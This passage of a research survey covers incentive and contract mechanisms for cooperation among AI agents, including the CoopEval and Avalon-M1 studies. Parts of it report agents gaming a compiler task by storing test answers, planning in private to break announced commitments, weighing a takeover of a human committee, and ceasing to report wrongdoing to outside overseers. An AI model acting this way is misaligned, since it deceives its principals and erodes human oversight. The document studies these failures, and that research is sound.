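Yang and colleagues illustrated the method with a game they call Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent can leave through a door and earn 10 points, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Neither has an incentive to pull the lever. Ordinary selfish agents scored a negative total, while LIO agents came close to the maximum of 9. The agent that left through the door learned to reward the other for pulling the lever. Agents with an ordinary "give reward" action sometimes found this solution too, but their results varied greatly between runs.

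In Clean Up, one of two LIO agents specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and gave it rewards. Their total reward was close to that of agents trained centrally on the joint reward. Yang and colleagues' ordinary agents competed for apples and received significantly less reward.

In LIO, an agent that gave reward to another did not always lose the same amount. The giver's objective subtracted the full amount in Escape Room but only one ten-thousandth of it in Clean Up, so giving 2 points lowered the objective by 0.0002. In the prisoner's dilemma, nothing was subtracted. Yang and colleagues kept the deduction small because a larger one could drive incentives to zero before either agent learned what incentives could achieve. The small deduction helps agents learn, but it means that most of what the recipient gets is new reward, which a designer would have to supply.

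This matters most when only one side uses the method. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and used incentives to make the other cooperate. If the incentives were only training signals and no money moved between the principals, the cooperator's principal would get 0, the worst payoff in the table, while its agent appeared to be earning a good reward. A recipient in LIO cannot reject an incentive, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might misuse incentives to exploit others. A contract with a veto protects an agent better, provided the agent evaluates the contract by its principal's payoff.

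### Seeing what happened

A contract can reward only what someone can check. If a camera records that the cleaner fired its beam but not whether any waste disappeared, the contract has to pay for firing, and the cleaner can earn money even when it misses. Full observability removes this problem in the theorem, but the problem would often arise in contracts between companies. A buyer's agent may be unable to tell whether a seller's agent searched carefully or gave up early.

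LIO agents had to learn this distinction. Yang and colleagues tested one apple collector's incentive function on three scripted partners, including one that cleaned successfully and one that fired at the river but missed. During much of training, the collector rewarded successful cleaning considerably more. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Its real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the collector no longer had a reason to distinguish misses from successful cleaning. A dishonest newcomer could then have earned rewards without cleaning. An explicit contract that rewards only waste removal would not drift this way, although it would still need an accurate count of the waste removed.

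Language model agents can write contracts for less predictable tasks, but someone has to decide whether the agents have fulfilled them. Yocum (2024), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, combined contracts with a mechanism for judging compliance and tested them on language model agents in Minecraft. Early evidence suggested that the contracts helped. In the earlier reinforcement learning work, agents bargained over one number in a fixed contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) instead has language model agents negotiate their own terms in open-ended conversation, and compares contracts in computer code with contracts in ordinary language. A program can automatically apply a contract written in code, but only to conditions that the contract's writers foresaw and that the program can measure. Ordinary language can cover more cases, but can lead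 to disputes about what the words mean.

### From training reward to money

In a simulation, enforcing a contract takes a few lines of code that subtract a number from one agent's reward and add it to another's. The environment makes every payment, so no agent can refuse to pay or run out of funds. Separately owned agents would need another way to enforce contracts, such as a deposit that a third party holds until the work is complete. The deposit would have to cover the largest fine, because a fine of 1.5 points deters an agent less if it has only 1 point to lose.

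Many agents also stop learning when their developers deploy them, so they no longer receive a reward that another agent could transfer. Their principals can still pay each other money, but a payment changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent cares about its principal's money or has instructions that take the payment into account. An agent that keeps learning from its profits after deployment is closer to the simulated agents, because a payment can become part of the signal it learns from. A contract can influence other agents only through their existing goals or through new instructions from their principals.

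Companies have begun to build the payment systems that such contracts would need. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of its request. The same year, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digitally signed records to show that a user authorised an agent to make a purchase. This helps settle whether the agent had the authority to commit the user.

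These systems can move money and record who approved a payment, but neither checks whether the seller did the work properly. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, addresses part of that problem with public registers of agents' identities, client feedback and the results of independent checks. A contract could make payment depend on such a check. The parties would then have to trust the checker, and an agent might avoid its fine by bribing the checker.

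## Contracts compared with other mechanisms in language model agents

Instead of using contracts, the operator of a platform for AI agents could publish the agents' records, offer a neutral program that acts on their behalf, or let the same agents meet repeatedly. *CoopEval* compares these options by giving the same language models the same games and changing only the mechanism.

The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model in the prompt to maximise its own total points. They labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on and left out the games' names so that the models could not just recall a textbook answer. Every possible match-up of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed each round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

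They played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the familiar payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each chose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both received that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number received 2 points more than it, and the other received 2 points less than it. As in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game, undercutting leads both players to the lowest number.
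- In the public goods game, three players each kept a point or put it into a fund, which grew by half and paid out equally to everyone. A contributed point returned only half a point to the contributor.
- In the trust game, player 1 decided whether to invest more money with player 2, who decided whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gave each player 10 points. If player 2 kept the returns on the full investment, it got 20 and player 1 got nothing. Without the extra investment or any sharing, each got 4.

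### What each mechanism changes

A contract in *CoopEval* attaches a payment to each action. For example, a prisoner's dilemma contract could give each player who cooperates 1.5 points from the other player. This produces the same payoffs as Christoffersen and colleagues' fine of 1.5 on a lone defector, so cooperating is each player's best choice.

A mediator is a third party to which players can delegate their move. Its plan is public and depends on how many players delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The option to delegate adds a row and a column to the table:

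| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself, whatever B does. This depends on the mediator's plan, because a mediator that also cooperated for a player who delegated alone would let the other player defect and get 3.

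Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing again after each round and could see the previous three rounds. This has the same effect as valuing the next round's payoff at 80% of the current one's, well above the 50% needed for lasting cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma. Under reputation, each agent played with a random partner each round. One version showed the partner's recent record, and the other also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on.

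Only contracts change the payoffs from the players' actions, and therefore the degree of common interest. Mediation, repetition and reputation change how each player can expect the others to respond. For example, every number in the mediation table comes from the original game, and a player who defects against a cooperator still gets 3.

Contracts are more flexible than mediators or repeated play when one player has to make a sacrifice, because they let the other player pay for it. Suppose player 1 can earn 1 point for itself or give it up so that player 2 earns 10. Neither a mediator nor repeated play can give player 1 more than 1 point per round, because the game contains no such payoff. If player 2 commits to paying 5 for the help, both get 5.

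The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each proposed one, and then all voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

### Welfare under each mechanism

The table below shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-performing models became more common.

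| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
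| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |

Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

Contracts had the highest average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. Contracts and mediation scored almost the same in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game.

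A high score does not always mean a good outcome for everyone. In the trust game, the average payoff is 10 whether player 2 shares the returns or keeps all 20 points, so both outcomes score 1. In the researchers' version of the Traveler's Dilemma, the players are competing sellers and the numbers they choose are their prices. Both sellers charging the highest price therefore counts as full cooperation, although their customers would consider it collusion.

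Reputation did surprisingly badly. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Showing them more of the history lowered cooperation further, although in theory it should help them distinguish a partner who cheats from one who punishes cheating.

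Tewolde, one of the researchers, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can work out what to do. A contract states the new incentives, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. Under reputation, the agent has to infer from a record of past games how its partner will behave. This explanation fits the models' written reasoning, where uncertainty about the other players appeared much more often under reputation. The agents also had no agreed rule for judging one another's records, and a reputation system that supplied one might work better.

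### Cooperation under selection

People may switch to agents that earn them more, and a mechanism that depends on generous agents could then fail. To test this, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a simulation in which strategies spread according to their success. The six models started with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, the models did not learn, but those with higher payoffs against the current population gained share from the others. If one model's payoff was 1 point higher than another's, the ratio of its share to the other's grew by about a tenth per step.

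Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points while the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28, because they could exploit its cooperation. As GPT-4o disappeared, the other models had no cooperator left to exploit, and their payoffs fell.

With contracts, mediation or repetition, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%. Defectors lost payments, missed the benefits of delegation or faced retaliation in later rounds, so models that cooperated reliably tended to earn more. Selection also removed much of the difference between contracts and mediation, because it shrank the shares of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which had often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

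In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, so early success could be misleading. A designer who tested agents only in a mixed population might have picked a model that does well mainly against weak opponents.

Users in the simulation could choose only among six models, and neither the set of models nor their instructions could change. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who choose both a model and the attitude they ask it to adopt. They copy the choices of more successful peers and occasionally try something at random. The population keeps fluctuating instead of settling on a single type of agent.

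*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which selection also had mixed effects. Agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another, and after each generation the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment could not rule out that the newcomers' strategies drifted in one direction regardless of which agents survived. Still, the differences between models are a reason not to assume that selection will favour cooperation whenever agents meet repeatedly.

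### Contracts that agents wrote themselves

Most proposed contracts could solve the simpler games because they made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. This was true of 94% of contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma, where Qwen3-30B's proposals accounted for the shortfall.

The trust game was harder. Claude's contracts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. One difficulty is that the contract needs larger payments. Once player 1 has invested, player 2 gains 10 points by keeping the returns instead of sharing them, so the payments have to favor sharing by at least 10 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, they have to favor cooperation by at least 1 point.

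A single good proposal was often enough, because the agents could usually recognise one. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players signed the winning contracts at even higher rates. Contracts in the trust game were an exception.

The weaker models had trouble even with good rules. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The researchers also tested the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and players only need to settle on it. Every mechanism except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. When agents only need to coordinate, a contract may add complexity without much benefit.

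Contracts could also divide the gains very unevenly. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points with contracts, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone contributes. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes, although its results varied widely. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent's right to refuse a contract protects its principal only if the agent can recognize which contracts to refuse.

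To study why the models made their choices, the researchers had GPT-5.2 check their written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The models often cited trust and influence over others under repetition and reputation, but rarely under contracts and mediation. They hardly ever mentioned inequality or a wish to beat the other player. This suggests that the models often cooperated because the mechanism made cooperation raise their own payoff. But the researchers had prompted them to maximise their own points, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its decision.

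### What the theory leaves open

The researchers proved that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each produce the payoffs of any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Each mechanism can do this in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue. For reputation based only on a partner's own record, the researchers proved a weaker result, with an ordinary Nash equilibrium instead of a subgame-perfect one.

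In the proof, the players follow a plan that leads to cooperation, and they return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. Like Geffner and colleagues' theorem on small promises, this shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, if all the other players intend to reject every contract, one player's signature makes no difference. Christoffersen and colleagues could rule out bad equilibria partly because their model let only one agent propose contracts.

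The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect contracts to beat mediation, or mediation to beat repetition. The ranking comes from how these models handled these particular implementations, and Tewolde warns against treating it as a general ranking of the mechanisms. The base games were also very small, with a single move and at most four actions each, and the prompt stated all the payoffs. A program monitored every action and transferred the points automatically, so no agent could break a contract it had signed.

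Without enforcement, agents may disagree about what a commitment means. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models announced their intentions before acting in repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke.

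### Longer tasks

Contracts have produced mixed results in more complex settings. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, two copies of the same model each tried to cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move cost a chip of the square's colour. Each player started with chips of only one colour, plus two neutral chips. Players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of these promises when payment was due.

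Contracts written in code, which made payments automatic, raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% without any. With contracts in ordinary language, both finished only 46% of the time. These contracts covered about as many squares as those in code, but usually too few to reach the goal. Players with these contracts then made fewer additional deals, often because they believed the contract was enough.

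Who benefited depended on what the contracts covered. When only one player needed help, contracts to pay for moves raised that player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the other player's. Contracts that transferred points at the end were often very unequal. On 39% of these boards, only one player was due any points from the other.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) found that contracts could do harm. They simulated a barter market in which 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and needed two others. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51 of 200, the researchers added agents that always cheated, until these made up almost half the market.

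The original agents earned a cumulative average of 1,556 points with mediation, 1,209 with communication alone and 1,130 with contracts. Signing a contract took several steps, and an agent could refuse at each one. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without any mechanism, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due despite a penalty for doing so.

These results conflict with *CoopEval* less than they seem to. Ng and Shen's agents traded repeatedly with the same neighbours and remembered who had cheated, so even their "no mechanism" condition included repetition and some reputation. A contract adds less when agents already have a reason to deal honestly. In the last 50 rounds, when cheating agents were most common, the original agents did about as well with contracts as without them. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences may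 be due to chance.

Repetition can become less reliable over long periods. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four games for up to 500 rounds. Showing the agents more previous rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two previous rounds, but 21% when it could see 80. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, which suggests that a few early defections in the record were provoking retaliation. *CoopEval* never showed its agents more than four previous rounds, so it could not have detected this effect.

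Agents played for points in all these experiments. The board game and the barter market used no models newer than the latest ones in *CoopEval*, so those two experiments do not show whether stronger models would write better contracts or find more ways around them.

### Mechanisms or kinder agents

A developer could instead instruct or train agents to care about one another. *CoopEval* argues against relying on this, because it works only if users and developers choose to do it. The operator of an open platform cannot force them to, and a user whose agent sacrifices points for others has a reason to switch to one that doesn't. GPT-4o's disappearance in the simulation without mechanisms illustrates this problem. Contracts and mediation don't require agents to care about one another, but someone has to build and run them.

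Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, reply that contracts cannot cover everything. In their example, two firms' AI agents develop software together. A contract can penalise an agent that contributes nothing, but it cannot reward effort that nobody can observe. Self-interested agents therefore do the minimum, even though both firms would gain if both agents worked harder. Agents that give enough weight to the other firm's results would make the effort anyway. Huang and colleagues model this by adding a multiple of social welfare to each agent's payoff, as Apt and Schäfer did.

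One theorem is that when contracts cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions, some welfare loss remains under every available mechanism. This follows almost directly from the assumption that in some of these situations, the best outcome is not an equilibrium under any of those mechanisms. The theorem's practical relevance therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. It fails in *CoopEval*, where contracts can depend on every action, but it is plausible for research, software and other work whose quality is hard to check.

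The two positions are compatible, and the computer scientist Zhijing Jin co-authored both papers. A contract can cover what the parties can verify, while concern for the other side guides how they act in everything else. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is a way to certify that an agent is cooperative. A firm that cannot verify another agent's effort may find that agent's motives just as hard to verify.

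## Training language model agents on one shared reward

A developer who controls every agent in a team can give them a common interest without contracts, by training them together on the team's result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Avalon-M1-Mini, this way, giving every agent in a team the same credit. They then tested how the trained agents behaved in games with individual payoffs and whether the agents would report wrongdoing to people outside the team.

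### A lead agent, its specialists and a deadline

An Avalon team starts with one lead agent, called the CEO. It reads the task, plans a team and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as "Data Engineer". All the agents run on the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

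During training, 16 teams attempt the same task. A team's advantage measures how far its agents' total reward is above or below the average of the 16 teams. Training makes everything the team's agents wrote more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token, or word fragment, in a team's output gets the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it.

If the average score is 60 and one team scores 80, training reinforces the specialist who found the answer and a specialist who only posted pointless messages equally. Over many attempts, useful work appears more often in good attempts than in bad ones, while pointless messages do not, so training gradually favors useful work. This takes a lot of data. The researchers began with 200 groups of attempts per training round and later used up to 900. They are unsure whether the method would work for hundreds of agents.

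A shared reward alone gives agents no reason to divide a task that one of them could do equally well. Zarov and colleagues therefore counted only the reward a team earned before a deadline, which they extended during training from two hours to just over five. They favoured tasks that gave partial credit, for example for the proportion of software tests passed, so that unfinished work still produced useful feedback. They also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than allowed, so team size was partly the designers' choice.

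### More thinking in less time

Over 200 training steps, the teams' average score on 16 tests outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. To measure what teamwork added, the researchers compared the trained model working alone with a team of up to eight specialists. They also tested two alternatives that used more computing power without teamwork. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and the same model chose the best of their answers.

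| Test | One agent | Team | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
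| Coding (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The team beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. But its large gain in mathematical proofs almost disappeared when the single agent wrote as much as the team. Across the tests where the team did better, having the single agent write more recovered about four fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents came within a point of the team on average.

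The team's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated that, at fixed computing speeds, a proof would take the team 48 minutes, compared with 132 minutes for the single agent that wrote as much. Overall, the team was about three times as fast as that agent and nearly twice as fast as the eight separate agents.

Larger teams did not help with coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, a single agent scored 27.5%, a team of up to two specialists scored 35.3%, and a team of up to eight scored 23.5%. The test had only 51 tasks, so the single agent solved just two more than the team of up to eight. The result on Terminal-Bench points the same way. Anthropic's researchers had also found most coding a poor fit for teams, because the parts of a program depend on one another. A shared reward gives agents a reason to handle these dependencies well, but it doesn't remove them. On long tasks, coordination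 took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

Some evidence suggests that training improved the teamwork itself. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model, scored lower as a team than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, though the unfamiliar message board and other tools may explain the lower scores. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their model to work alone on the same tasks for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the collective reward and how much from practice.

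### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

The teams changed how they organised themselves during training. In software-building tasks, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires in the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. Other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The lead was more the main builder than a manager, spending 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

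The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to around 60%. One would expect this from a collective reward, since an agent that helps a teammate benefits as much as if it had done the work itself.

The designers also created the CEO role and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. They acknowledge that these choices, and the descriptions of human organisations in the model's original training text, may explain some of the results.

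### Cooperation when payoffs are individual

If training on a collective reward gave agents a general concern for one another, they should also become more cooperative in games where each has its own payoff. Zarov and colleagues tested this with versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200. The results were mixed:

- In a public goods game, agents contributed about half of their points at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half again at the end. When the game included a punishment stage, they contributed 94% to 97% throughout.
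- In a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a hare, which guaranteed 4 points, and a stag, which required at least six hunters. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.
- In a game between two teams, agents could keep points, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefited everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. Agents kept more for themselves, and the common pool never received more than 1%.
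- In a fishing game, agents asked for close to the sustainable amount at every stage, and the stock never collapsed.
- In a survival scenario, two members of a crew of eight had to leave so that the air would last for the rest. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.20 per run. But at step 200, in 2 of 30 runs, most of the agents chosen by lot refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

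In the stag hunt, less cooperation doesn't have to mean more selfishness, because an agent that wanted the highest total for the group should still choose the hare if it expected too few others to choose the stag. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not mention self-interest more often. The public goods game is stronger evidence against a general concern for the group, because an agent that valued the others' points as much as its own would contribute everything, whatever the others did.

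Zarov and colleagues conclude that the agents' cooperation became more conditional. It persisted when the rules enforced it or when it benefited the agents during the game, and declined when it depended on trust. The collective reward had given the agents little practice with that kind of trust, because a teammate could never gain at their expense.

### Agents that refused to do harm but stopped reporting it

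The researchers also placed the agents in three scenarios in which they could do something harmful, refuse, or refuse and tell a human. In the first, agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, agents faced pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack in order to pass an evaluation. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times with each of ten saved versions of the model.

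The agents almost always refused. None of the 2,400 agents in the first scenario took control, although about nine in ten or more considered it at every stage. At least 99% of the engineers refused to sign the report, and no agent joined the attack. The table shows how often the agents also reported the problem.

| Scenario | What the researchers counted | Step 50 | Middle of training | Step 200 |
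|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to an inspector-general | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
| Doctored safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |

Reporting fell sharply and stayed low in the first and third scenarios. In the second it recovered to 68% at step 190, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. The agents generally still recognised the problems. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, though in only 70% at step 200. The researchers changed the model behind the agents applying pressure from step 186, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but reporting had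 almost disappeared by step 150.

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity". They hypothesize that agents came to focus on their own team because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside it. Under a deadline, a report also takes time that the team could use to earn reward. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why reporting to the regulator recovered, and the experiments do not isolate the cause.

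Training the model alone on the same tasks might have had the same effect. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their task was more complex or when they had other options. Comparing single-agent and team training would show whether the collective reward matters. Zarov and colleagues plan to experiment with rewarding external reports. The reward would have to depend on whether a report was justified, or agents could earn it with false alarms.

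### A common interest in the wrong result

Agents that share an interest with one another may not share one with the people their actions affect. The collective advantage made Avalon's training a common-interest game, but the buyers of an unsafe product are not players in that game. A collective reward also does not solve what Dafoe and colleagues call the "vertical" problem of alignment between the agents and their principal.

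Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to the training tasks after finding flaws, including many ways to earn reward without doing the intended work. In one task, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the answers in a table. It scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Under a collective advantage, a trick like this reinforces everything the team wrote, including the work of teammates who had no part in the trick.

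Peer review offers limited protection, because the reviewer receives the same reward as the agent it reviews. In a task to design an optical component, a reviewer found that a teammate's design scored 0.00148, not the reported 0.167681. Catching this mistake helped the team, but a reviewer that exposed a trick the grader had missed would lower its own reward. A designer who wants honest review therefore has a reason to give the reviewer a different reward from the rest of the team.

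### Other ways to reward a team

The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose to train only the orchestrator in its Kimi K2.5 model, the agent that divides the work, and kept the sub-agents' weights frozen. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers did this because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit and because training all the agents together can be unstable. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds that the training tasks were difficult to finish without working in parallel, though they did not instruct the orchestrator to do so. Moonshot says the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

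*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes the orchestrator's reward as the sum of three parts: one for the result of the task, one for working in parallel and one for sub-agents that finish their work. The last two encourage the orchestrator to try delegating. Their weights shrink to zero during training because otherwise the orchestrator could earn reward by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful. The sub-agents are frozen and learn nothing from the team's result, so the orchestrator has to learn to work with them as they are.

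A second option is to add individual rewards to the team reward. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) give each agent

reward = α × (team reward) + (its own local reward).

In one example, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward is the share of its own tests that a correct reference program passes, so the tester can score well even if the coder does badly.

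The local reward can also create a conflict. Suppose demanding tests would help the coder reach a pass rate of 0.9, but the tester would get some of them wrong and earn a local reward of 0.9. Easy tests would earn it 1.0 but leave the coder at 0.7. The tester's total reward is 0.9α + 0.9 with demanding tests and 0.7α + 1.0 with easy ones, so if α is below 0.5, it earns more from easy tests even though they lower the coder's pass rate. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 without further tuning. Their trained teams reached 96.0% to 99.5% on long planning tasks, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for single agents trained by reinforcement learning, but this comparison doesn't show how much the local rewards contributed.

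Developers can also keep one team reward and change only how agents learn from it. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's results with that agent's own average instead of the team's. Suppose a team succeeds in six of ten attempts at a task. It calls its search agent only in five attempts that are going badly, and one of those succeeds. The team's average is 60%, but the search agent's is 20%. Measured against 60%, most of what the search agent writes looks harmful, however well it searches. Using the agent's own average removes this bias without changing which results earn reward. In the paper's experiments, this change raised average accuracy by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, and made training much more stable.

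Other methods reward each agent for its estimated contribution. If a team earns 8 points and would have earned 5 without a certain agent, that agent's reward is 3. If the agent could raise the team's result to 9, its reward would be 4. Subtracting the 5 points, which the agent cannot influence, leaves its incentives unchanged but makes it less likely to become "lazy". However, these methods have to estimate what the team would have earned without the agent, and an error could reward agents for appearing useful.

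*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a related method that trains a main agent and its sub-agents together and assigns the team's advantage according to how much each sub-agent's report contributed. Methods that estimate the contribution of a single message are rarer, and Zhang found only one among 84 selected works on teams of language models and related topics. The results of these methods come from different models and tasks, so they do not show which reward design works best.

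### From a shared reward to a shared goal

Most agents no longer receive a training reward after deployment, so it matters why they learned to cooperate. An Avalon agent might help a teammate because it wants the team to succeed, because helping has become a habit on this kind of message board, or because it has learned what graders favour, like the models that Højmark and colleagues studied. The team earns the same reward in each case, so the reward does not distinguish between these reasons. Agents that cooperate for different reasons could behave differently when the teammate is a stranger, when the agents' principals have conflicting interests, or when no grader is present.

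Working with unfamiliar partners is difficult even when agents have the same interests. Agents often train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, and may settle on arbitrary conventions that other agents don't know. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that such agents struggle with new partners, so researchers test them in cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs.

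*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) reports such tests with language models from different developers. In one game, an agent called Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a second agent, Bob, has to guess which. Both receive the same reward, which is 10 points if Bob is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either agent can also end the game for a small reward.

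If Alice and Bob have no agreed meaning for the light, Bob's guess is right half the time and they average 0 points. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Yet many models used the light. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, which worked with copies of itself. In one failed game, Gemini recognised that the choice was arbitrary but made it anyway, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Pairs of different models scored well below 5.

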